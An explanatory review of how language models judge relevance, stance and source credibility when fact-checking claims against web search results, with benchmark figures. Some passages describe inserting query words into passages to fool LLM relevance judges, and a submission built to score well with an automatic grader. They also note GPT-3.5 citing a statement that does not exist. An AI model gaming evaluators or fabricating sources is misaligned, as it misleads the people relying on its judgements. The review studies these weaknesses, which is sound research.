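# How Well Language Models Judge Web Search Results When Checking Claims, and How Their Errors Reach the Verdict

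## How does a language model get from a web search to a verdict?

Claim verification, also called fact-checking, is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Fact-checking organisations do this by hand, while automated systems use a search engine to find pages and a language model to read some of them and give a verdict. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design as two stages, a retriever that selects evidence and a verifier that predicts whether the evidence supports the claim. Each stage involves several smaller decisions, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a wrong verdict. Two of these decisions require judgement: which search results are relevant to the claim, and which publishers to trust.

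### One claim, from query to verdict

On 26 October 2020, several news sites reported that Manchester United midfielder Paul Pogba had left the French national team over President Emmanuel Macron's remarks about Islam. The story was false. Pogba called it "100% unfounded" the same day, according to Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020). *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim to introduce CONFACT, a dataset of claims whose search results contradict one another. A Google search for the Pogba claim returned pages from the BBC and Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, that contradicted each other.

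A system first has to turn the claim into a query. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each claim as a yes/no question, here something like "Did Paul Pogba retire from international football over Macron's comments?" The baseline in *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) searches with only the claim's verbs, nouns and adjectives, then searches again with questions that a model has written about the claim. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) also starts from questions, but has a model turn each one into a shorter query, because whole questions were often too long to find much. The *AVERITEC* baseline and *ClaimCheck* both drop pages published after the claim, so that a later article cannot reveal the answer. When a rumour lasts only a day, a cut-off set a few hours too early removes the denial while leaving the rumour in the results.

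The search engine returns a ranked list. Each entry has an address, a title and a snippet (a line or two of extracted text), and the system can also download the full page. The address alone can be informative. For example, the Mehr page's address contains the words "Pogba quits". When Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 label pages as supporting or refuting a claim, one of their three prompts gave it only the page's address.

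Most systems split web pages into passages and rank those, because whole pages are long. Ge and colleagues split the top ten pages into passages of at most 256 words and kept the five with the highest BM25 scores. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for length. The alternative, dense retrieval, converts texts into lists of numbers and compares those, so a passage can match the query without sharing its words. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over both rankings, where r is its position counted from zero. A passage that comes first in one ranking and third in the other scores 1/60 + 1/62, or about 0.033, roughly twice the score of a passage that comes first in one and does not appear in the other.

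Next, a slower and more thorough model reorders the candidates, a step called reranking. Pavlíček and colleagues use a model that processes the claim together with each of up to 40 candidate passages. The system in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), which won a 2025 fact-checking competition, also reranks for variety. It retrieves 40 chunks of text and keeps ten that are close to the claim but unlike one another, weighting closeness three times as heavily as variety. This could matter a good deal for the Pogba claim, since copies of one news report might otherwise fill all ten places.

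The passages that remain form the evidence packet, the limited set that the model reads before it gives a verdict. Its size varies widely. Pavlíček and colleagues allow eight passages and 16,000 characters in total, while Ullrich and Drchal pass on as many as 60,000 characters, around 33 standard pages. In ClaimCheck, the model fills the packet itself. It reads the top five pages one after another and classifies each as answering the question, highly relevant to the claim without answering the question, or useless.

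In the last step, the system reads the evidence and decides on a verdict. Ullrich and Drchal do this in one request to Qwen3, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model writes up to ten questions, answers them from numbered sources and scores every possible verdict from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring verdict is the final one. The 2023 AVeriTeC baseline instead uses a small model to label each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, then applies a fixed rule: only supporting evidence gives "supported", only refuting evidence gives "refuted", a mixture gives "conflicting evidence", and anything else gives "not enough evidence". This rule would produce "conflicting evidence" for the BBC page and the Mehr page. The right verdict is "refuted", but a system can reach it from those two pages only if it has some reason to trust one over the other.

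Some systems check the model's answer before accepting it. Pavlíček and colleagues have the model give an overall verdict, plus a label and a confidence for every passage. Their program accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if at least one passage's label agrees with it at a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it substitutes "not enough information". For the test claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country, the search found the right sentence, and the model (Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters) reasoned correctly that the claim was false but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

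A system can also repeat this loop several times. A search agent is a language model that chooses which searches to run and which pages to read before it answers, so the model, rather than a fixed program, determines when there is enough evidence.

### Relevance, credibility, stance and sufficiency

Getting from a search to a verdict takes four different judgements, which are easy to confuse because a good page passes all of them. Pages about the Pogba story help tell them apart because they pass some and fail others.

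Relevance is how much a search result bears on the claim, whether or not its content is true. DW's *Mesut Özil quits Germany over Erdogan controversy* (2018) is credible because it comes from an established broadcaster, but it is irrelevant because it concerns another player in another country. It shares much of the claim's vocabulary (a footballer, a national team, a president, a resignation), so a ranking formula that counts shared words may well place it high.

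Source credibility is how likely a page's publisher or author is to report accurately. Mehr's page is highly relevant and takes a clear position, but Ge and colleagues note that Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, flags the agency as untrustworthy. Because credibility describes the publisher, it is a rough guide to any single article, and it is harder to apply when outlets copy one another. BOOM's *No, Pogba Has Not Quit The French National Team Over Macron's Remarks* traces the rumour to 195sports, an Arabic-language website. The Sun, a British tabloid, credited "various Middle Eastern news sources", according to the Associated Press report in Sports Illustrated's *Paul Pogba Disputes 'Fake' Report He's Quitting France National Team* (2020). A model that counts each such page as independent evidence will overestimate the support for the claim.

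Stance is whether a passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Republic World's *Did Pogba retire?* (2020) is relevant but describes the rumours without clearly taking a side, so it has no usable stance. Cutting pages into passages can also hide a page's stance. The Alt News fact-check rejects the claim, but it opens by recounting the reports that Pogba had retired, and a passage taken from those first lines could easily look like support.

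Sufficiency is whether the passages together are enough to settle the claim. The Week's *Paul Pogba to quit French national team over Macron's comments on Islam* (2020) is relevant and supports the claim, but it isn't enough to settle it because the article says neither the player nor the football association had confirmed the news. Manchester United's *United back Pogba over unfounded reports* (2020) is enough because it includes Pogba's own denial. The BBC's report was also a denial. The fijivillage article *Paul Pogba to take legal action over reports he was quitting France*, which credits BBC Sport, says Pogba promised to sue over "total fake" stories.

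A passage can also seem to contradict a claim without refuting it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. The researchers advised their annotators to answer "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. Some claims need evidence from two pages. To check their claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, one page must place the riots in Los Angeles County and another must give the county's rank.

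### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Most experiments on claim verification use one of two datasets, or claims drawn from them. One is FEVER, which Thorne and colleagues released in 2018 with 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning, and other annotators checked them against Wikipedia and labeled them "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, annotators also marked the sentences that settle the claim, which are called gold evidence. This evidence is incomplete, containing only 72% of the usable sentences found when a few annotators searched all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit. A system can therefore find good evidence and get no credit for it. A later set, FEVER 2.0, adds claims written to make systems fail.

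AVeriTeC is closer to what fact-checkers do. Schlichtkrull and colleagues collected 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had checked, and annotators recorded the evidence as questions with answers from the web. To test whether this evidence was sufficient, another annotator who saw only the questions and answers had to reach the same verdict. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label also covers claims that are technically true but misleading. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a politician's claim that the USA had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions did fall between 2007 and 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. For that competition, the organisers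 enlarged the dataset to 5,783 claims and stored a collection of web documents for each.

AVeriTeC's labels are unbalanced because journalists mostly choose doubtful claims to check. In the original test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, and each of the two rarest labels applies to only about 6%. AVeriTeC's own score counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. The drop in the winning score from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 does not show that systems got worse, because the organisers had changed how they compare evidence and the 2025 rules allowed only open models on a single graphics card, with a minute per claim.

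### What the scores measure

Recall at k is the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first k results. If annotators marked two passages as evidence and one of them is in the top five, recall at 5 is 0.5. Recall can depend heavily on k. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, Usmanova and colleagues measured a simple keyword method's recall at 0.22 for the top five results and 0.81 for the top twenty.

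Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. It can make a poor system look good when one label is much more common than the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct verdicts for each label. Pavlíček and colleagues tested their system on 100 AVeriTeC claims, 66 of them refuted. A program that always answers "refuted" would have an accuracy of 66% on these claims but a balanced accuracy of 25%, because it gets one label entirely right and the other three entirely wrong. Their system had an accuracy of 65.0%, slightly below that program's, and a balanced accuracy of 57.6%.

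Macro-F1 corrects for the same problem and also penalises a model for using a label too often. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's uses of it that are right, and recall R is the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels. One part of the CONFACT dataset has 611 yes/no questions, and the answer to 486 of them is no. Always answering "no" gives 79.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 44 out of 100. Ge and colleagues had three small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral 7B) answer from each passage separately and then take a majority vote. The vote reached about 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 46, hardly better than always answering "no".

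Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 pages and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Variants of kappa estimate c differently and can give quite different results. After a second group of annotators relabelled 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues calculated agreement in two ways from the same answers. They got 0.619 with a version that treats all labels as equally likely and 0.503 with Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common each label is. The first figure corresponds to raw agreement on about 71 of the 100 claims.

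Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, for instance an expert's and a model's rankings of news sites by credibility. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If the model swaps the expert's top two of five sites and leaves the rest alone, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9. Only the order matters, so a model that rates every site far too generously still scores 1 if it ranks them in the expert's order.

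### Three senses of "reliable"

Researchers call a model's judgements reliable in at least three senses, and a model can be reliable in one of them only.

One way to evaluate a model is to measure its agreement with people, using kappa or rank correlation. People seem to be an imperfect standard, since AVeriTeC's annotators agreed on 71 in 100 verdicts. Their labels also depend on their instructions. For example, a model that labels "Shakira is Canadian" as "refuted" contradicts FEVER's guidelines, even though Shakira isn't Canadian.

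Another is stability, which means giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the request. Pavlíček and colleagues sent Qwen 3.5 the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only one claim on each of the three datasets. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual verdicts change, which matters to anyone checking a single claim. Stability is also easy to achieve, since the program that always answers "refuted" is perfectly stable.

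The remaining sense is that the verdicts are correct. Users want this, but a model can reach a correct verdict without using evidence properly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, without web access, about a claim on the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens. The model correctly answered "supported", but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

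## How well do models judge whether a search result is relevant?

Search engineers have compared models with people on relevance more often than on any of the other judgements, because they need graded results to compare search engines. The best-known human grades come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of these comparisons use search queries, such as "do goldfish grow", instead of claims, so they are indirect evidence about claim verification.

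### Three ways to ask

A model can score one result, choose the better of two, or rank a whole list. Scores usually come from a short scale. On the scale TREC used for web passages, 0 means the passage is unrelated to the query, 1 means it is related but does not answer the query, 2 means it contains some answer, which may be unclear or buried, and 3 means it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

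Scoring 100 results one at a time takes 100 requests. Comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 9,900 if the program shows each pair in both orders to check that position makes no difference. A model can order the whole list in a single request, but the prompt has to hold all the passages. Scoring can be cheap. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had models score 4,222 passages one at a time, for $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4. Grouping candidates in one request also saves money. In a test of image and caption search, *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 all the candidates for a query at once, and 200 requests produced 6,554 labels for about $6.

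When a model labels documents in a batch, however, the relevance of earlier documents can influence the labels of later ones, as Chen and colleagues found in an experiment cited in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025). People show the same bias, and scoring passages separately avoids it.

### The 2024 study: generous labels and inserted words

Alaofi, Thomas and their co-authors, from RMIT University and Microsoft, compared nine models' relevance labels with those of NIST's assessors, who had called 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4o came closest, calling between 32% and 41% relevant, depending on the prompt. Claude 3 Opus called between 50% and 71% relevant, and Cohere's Command-R+ between 70% and 84%. A "not relevant" label was therefore more reliable than a "relevant" one. With the shortest prompt, the assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "not relevant" labels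 but only 56% of its "relevant" ones.

Many of the wrongly accepted passages contained the words of the query. For "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that asked what a business architect does and what the career path is, but answered neither question. To test whether the query words were responsible, the researchers inserted queries into passages of 100 random words. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave 26% of these nonsense passages the top grade, while GPT-4o correctly gave practically all of them zero. Real but irrelevant passages with the query inserted were harder to grade. GPT-4o's labels for these were on average 0.16 grades too high, and those of Command-R, a smaller Cohere model, were 1.39 grades too high.

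This matters for web search because people have long stuffed pages with likely search terms to get them ranked higher. It also shows a weakness of kappa as a measure. The larger models' kappas were mostly within the range earlier studies had found between human judges, and the shortest prompt did well on kappa but much worse on the insertion test.

Models have sometimes been too strict. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the documents they had rejected but only 50% of those they had accepted. Microsoft's *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) also describes a model that rejected too many documents, 44% compared with the assessors' 33%. The prompt seems to account for a good part of the difference between strict and generous judgments, so it is hard to call a given model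 either one without specifying the prompt. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 labeled 31% of passages relevant when it had to explain its label and 57% when the prompt asked how useful the passage would be for a report.

### Newer models, and whether they can replace assessors

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two TREC collections. When the models had to answer yes or no, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%, with kappas of 0.16 to 0.42. On the four-point scale, kappa fell to between 0.09 and 0.24, and the models typically erred by giving an irrelevant passage a low or middling grade instead of a zero. *TRUE* (2025), a framework for getting relevance labels from models, reached kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45, which were also higher when it merged neighbouring grades.

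Yu and colleagues also found that the probabilities models assigned to their own labels did not help identify their mistakes. On one collection, Qwen 3's average confidence was 0.977 for passages it correctly called relevant and 0.976 for those it wrongly called relevant.

Asking models to compare two passages worked better. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the model's preference changed with the order, which happened for 24% to 45% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, the models were right 85% to 93% of the time. Comparisons can therefore be dependable even with small models, but only with this check, which doubles the number of requests and leaves many pairs undecided.

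In the same study, Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the insertion test. For the goldfish query, they opened irrelevant passages with one of three sentences: an answer that avoided the query's words by referring to "orange cyprinids", a sentence that listed "goldfish" and "grow" without answering, or the query itself. Gemma 3 gave the top grade to most passages that opened with the query, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Most models gave the passages with a real answer only a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues consider these grades too low, although a 2 seems fair for a passage that answers the query in one sentence and is otherwise irrelevant.

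Larger models have not solved the problem, at least on complicated requests. For TREC's 2025 evaluation, the organisers replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences that covered several topics, and assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 by how many of the topics it covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 sets of their own relevance labels for a new task, and the best agreed with the assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34. The evaluation counts ties separately, so the remainder includes ties as well as disagreements.

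However, the organisers' own model labels worked well for ranking the search systems that took part. A group of models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results of 46 system runs on 22 requests. The models and the human assessors put the same two systems first and second, and the overall orders were close, although one system fell from fourth place to eighth. Both findings can be true because a system's score averages many labels. If a model overrates results by about the same amount for every system, the order does not change. Upadhyay and colleagues found looser agreement on individual requests, where there are fewer labels to average.

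The dispute over replacing human assessors is largely about whether differences between human and model labels matter if both produce similar rankings of search systems. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested replacement at TREC in 2024 and found that assessors applied stricter criteria than the model. Supporters of replacement point instead to the system rankings, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites correlations of 0.8 and higher between rankings made from human labels and those made from model labels, as measured by Kendall's tau. Balog and colleagues summarise the critics' three main replies. Clarke and Dietz argue that model labels are least dependable among the best systems, where researchers most need to see differences. They also describe a submission designed to score well with the automatic grader, which ranked it fifth, while human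 assessors ranked it 28th. Soboroff objects that relevance depends on what a particular person already knows, which a model's label cannot settle.

Confidence did not track accuracy for Yu and colleagues' four models. If it did, a compromise could save a lot of work, with the model deciding the cases it is confident about and people judging the rest.

For claim verification, agreement on single passages matters more than agreement on system rankings. A checker picks perhaps eight or ten passages for one claim, and if it drops the only passage that denies the claim, its good choices on other claims do not correct that error.

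### The citation-verifier benchmark

A team at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers ran a test closer to claim checking. AI research tools write long reports in which each statement cites a web page, and a second model can check these citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues built a report on 25 subjects, from sourdough to black holes, and deliberately spoiled about 60% of its statements. They used 19 kinds of edit, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to real pages on the wrong topic. This gave 624 pairs of a statement and a cited page. Eight models then judged whether the page in each pair was relevant and, as a separate question, whether it supported the statement's facts.

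| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
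| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

The F1 scores cover only the "pass" label, which inflates them for relevance. In the reference labels, 79.3% of the pages are relevant, so a program that always answered "relevant" would have an F1 of about 0.885, higher than six of the eight models. Its kappa would be zero, so kappa is the better measure here. On factual support, where only 18.4% of pairs pass, a program that always answered "pass" would have an F1 of about 0.31, and every model scores far above that. The differences between models on support are within the margin of error. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but GPT-5-mini, one of the cheap models, was best on relevance.

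The relevance scores also vary so much because the question was ambiguous. One statement in the report said that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum of terms and cited a calculus textbook, which says the sum is infinite. The page is on topic, and Leung and colleagues count it as relevant but unsupportive. Yet their relevance prompt also asked whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims", and a model that took this literally would fail the page. The researchers found that on-topic pages with the wrong facts were the most common source of disagreement about relevance. All eight judges passed fewer pages than the reference labels did (between 42.9% and 72.0%), as one would expect if some of them were also checking facts. A judge's low relevance score may therefore reflect a different reading of the question more than poor judgement. Scores that mix relevance with credibility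 can cause the same confusion.

The reference labels come mostly from models too. A council of six models, including two of the eight judges, labelled every pair, and a human reviewer then checked all 1,248 decisions. The council was unanimous on 870, and the reviewer settled the other 378 (263 about relevance and 115 about support). Using the council's labels probably favours the two judges that sat on it, GPT-5-mini, which leads on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which leads on support. The reviewer may also have been inclined to accept unanimous verdicts. The disputed cases offer a partial check, because the reviewer had to choose between conflicting labels. In those cases GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with an F1 of 0.832, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on support. No council member reliably matched the reviewer, with agreement on disputed relevance decisions ranging from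 38% to 85%.

The judges caught most false statements, rejecting about 86% of even the subtlest edits and nearly all outright negations. Their more common mistake on support was rejecting sound citations, at rates from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. In a claim checker, this error would discard good evidence. The benchmark consists of one artificial report, though, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary search results.

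### When a model grades another model's ranking

If one model ranks search results and another grades them, both are estimating how relevant a text is to a query, so the grader may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Researchers call this circularity, and it gets worse if the rankers are also trained on labels that models have produced.

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. They took the top 100 passages from a BM25 keyword search and had several language models rerank them. For comparison, they also made an "oracle" ranking, which sorts the same passages by the human assessors' grades, and five worse versions of it, in which they swapped good results with bad ones. They scored every ranking twice, once with human labels and once with labels from Gemini models. The score, NDCG@10, is based on the first ten results and is higher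 when relevant results are nearer the top, with a maximum of 1.

On the 2019 queries, the oracle scored 0.892 with human labels and a reranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reranker came out ahead, 0.947 to 0.864. RankT5, which uses an older Google model rather than Gemini, also rose, from 0.731 to 0.916. Across all 14 rankings, Kendall's tau between the human order and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was only 0.08 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020. When Balog and colleagues compared only the oracle and its damaged versions, it was 0.60 and 0.87. The high correlations reported from TREC therefore depend on which systems are compared, because a large field of good and bad systems is easy to put in roughly the right order.

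Some of the reversal comes from the experiment's design. The oracle sorts passages by the same labels used to score it, so it must come first under those labels. A second group of human assessors would presumably have given it a lower score too. Without that second group, we can't tell how much of the reversal is a preference for model rankings and how much is ordinary disagreement between judges. Even so, a model ranker that looks better than the assessors' own ordering is a good reason not to let models grade each other without some human labels.

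The study found no evidence that models prefer text written by models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 pairs of query and passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites got slightly more low grades. Putting rewritten text into the oracle ranking changed its score from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 queries, and neither change was statistically significant. The test used only one model to rewrite and one to judge, both from 2024. Because simple rewriting keeps the content of a human-written page, the result is weak evidence about pages that a model has invented from scratch.

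### Ranking by what settles the claim

Even perfect relevance labels would not give a claim checker the best set of passages. Suppose the claim is that the album *Telos* is by a band formed in New York City. To refute it, the checker needs both a sentence stating that *Telos* is an album by Forevermore and another stating that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. A third sentence that repeats who made the album is as relevant as the first but adds nothing. A system that scores each sentence separately cannot detect which sentences need to be combined and which repeat each other.

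*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and proposes ranking sentences so that a reader can stop as early as possible. A ranking's score is 1/(m − b + 1), where m is the number of sentences a reader has to read before the evidence is sufficient and b is the smallest number that could have been enough. If the repeated sentence comes between the two useful ones, m is 3 and b is 2, so the score is 0.5.

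One study compared two methods on 1,000 claims from FEVER and two other datasets. In the one-shot method, a model orders all the sentences at once. In the incremental method, it picks one sentence at a time in light of those it already has, which takes one request per sentence. The incremental method raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.75 with GPT-4o and from 0.71 to 0.75 with Qwen3-235B. The gain came mainly from claims that need several sentences. For GPT-4o, it was 0.02 where one sentence was enough and 0.09 where two were necessary. A small model trained to label single sentences as supporting or contradicting a claim scored 0.67 on one-sentence claims but only 0.12 on two-sentence ones, because one of the two sentences often looks neutral by itself. Every method did worse as claims needed more sentences, and no model in the main test scored above 0.52 on claims that needed three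 or more. On a different subset of the claims, the reasoning model o3 scored 0.88 overall, against 0.83 for GPT-4o.

Five computer science students then checked 100 claims. They reached the right verdict 94% of the time with incrementally ranked evidence, after reading 2.48 sentences on average, and 74% of the time with a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected, after reading 3.85. Most of the difference came from claims they could not decide, which made up 5% with the ranking and 23% with the fixed set. The comparison is a little unfair to the fixed set, because readers of the ranking could keep going until they had enough evidence, while the others could not ask for more. Every claim had sufficient evidence among the candidates, so the study does not show whether a model can tell when the evidence it has found is insufficient.

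Another approach is to rank sources by whether they support the claim. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) did this for a competition in which systems had to find the scientific paper behind a social media post in English, German or French. The system searches 10,000 papers for 100 candidates, and Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scores each one against the post. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, then reads the top ten together and moves the paper that best supports the claim to first place. It reads only ten because running so large a model on more would be expensive.

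The competition's measure, MRR@5, is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct paper; a search scores zero if the paper is not in the first five. On the validation data, the initial search scored 0.639. Reranking by similarity raised this to 0.742, and the support step added 0.023, for 0.765. Two smaller models doing the support step added 0.013 and 0.015. On the official test, the system scored 0.763 and came first of 37 teams, only 0.005 ahead of the next.

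It is unclear how much of the last gain comes from asking about support, because the final step also uses a far larger model and shows it ten papers at once instead of one. The prompts also don't clearly separate support from relevance, since the similarity step already asks whether the paper supports the post, while the final step asks for the most relevant paper. Schreieder and colleagues did not run the large model with a plain relevance question, which would have isolated the effect of asking about support.

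Ranking pages by how well they support a claim is also risky outside this competition, where the aim was to find the paper a post was based on. A claim checker has to find evidence against the claim too. If it ranked pages about Paul Pogba by support, the reports of his retirement would rank above his own denial. Ranking by sufficiency avoids this problem, because a page that refutes the claim settles it just as well as one that supports it.

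## How well do models rate the credibility of a source?

Researchers test how well models judge publishers by comparing the models' ratings with those of professional website raters, mostly NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). These expert ratings have gaps and sometimes disagree with each other, which limits what the comparison can show.

### What the experts rate

Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news and information sites from 0 to 100. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, the score is the sum of points for nine criteria with different weights. The criterion worth the most, at 22 points, is that a site does not repeatedly publish false content. Others cover correcting errors, separating news from opinion and avoiding deceptive headlines, and a quarter of the points are for transparency. A site can therefore lose points without publishing anything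 false.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates sources on factual reporting and political bias, and labels their credibility as high, medium or low. It acknowledges that no accepted formula exists for measuring bias, and uses standard categories and documented evidence to make its raters' judgements less subjective.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, which together cover 11,520 sites. Rank correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The lowest figures probably involve the Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites and so can't rank the others. The table shows some of the ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1. The company Ad Fontes Media rates articles for reliability and bias. The last column comes from a panel of eight professional fact-checkers.

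| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The raters put these sites in nearly the same order but use the scale differently. Researchers often treat a NewsGuard score below 60 as "unreliable". By the same threshold, 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated would count as unreliable, but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the two chose different sites. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, an audit of NewsGuard's ratings from 2019 to 2024, found that a few high-traffic sites, including Breitbart and Germany's Bild, have scores near 60, so a study's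 results can depend heavily on which side of the threshold those sites fall.

Coverage is a bigger problem for claim verification. When Lin and colleagues collected their data, NewsGuard had rated 8,178 sites and they obtained MBFC ratings for 3,216 sites, but only 1,691 were in both sets. According to NewsGuard's *FAQ*, the company works in only nine countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand) and has rated the sites that account for at least 95% of online engagement in each. The rest probably include a great many small sites, and a search on an obscure claim may well lead to one of them. MBFC leaves satire sites and aggregators out of its counts, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube are another gap, because one rating can't describe everything people post there. Lin and colleagues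 excluded them from their analysis.

### Rating a site from its name

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compared models' ratings with the combined ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled. The latest version covers 7,523 sites and nine models, nearly all from 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Each model received only a site's address and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no information about the site.

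The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's. This means that a model puts roughly two in three pairs of sites in the same order as the experts, while two models agree on the order of roughly four in five. Since the models agree more with one another than with the experts, they probably share many of their errors. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models learned from similar descriptions of news outlets in their training data. Averaging the ratings of several models would therefore not help much.

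A correlation of 0.50 is towards the lower end of the range of agreement between expert sets. Results also depend on the measure, because ranking sites of similar quality is harder than telling good ones from bad ones. GPT-3.5, an older model, also had a correlation of 0.50, but Williams and colleagues, whose study Yang and Menczer cite, found that it was right about 78% of the time when it only had to classify sites as reliable or unreliable.

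Larger models' ratings did not match the experts' noticeably better, but among models from the same company, the larger ones were more likely to refuse to rate an unfamiliar site. Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, received ratings from all nine models. Smaller models answered more often and more often mistook one site for another. For example, aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five of the nine models identified it as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. A refusal is more useful to a claim checker than a wrong guess, because the system can then look for other information about the site.

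### Political lean

For 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer also had a measure of the audience's partisan lean, based on which sites registered Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. They subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating and compared the results for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. In their default settings, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant lean.

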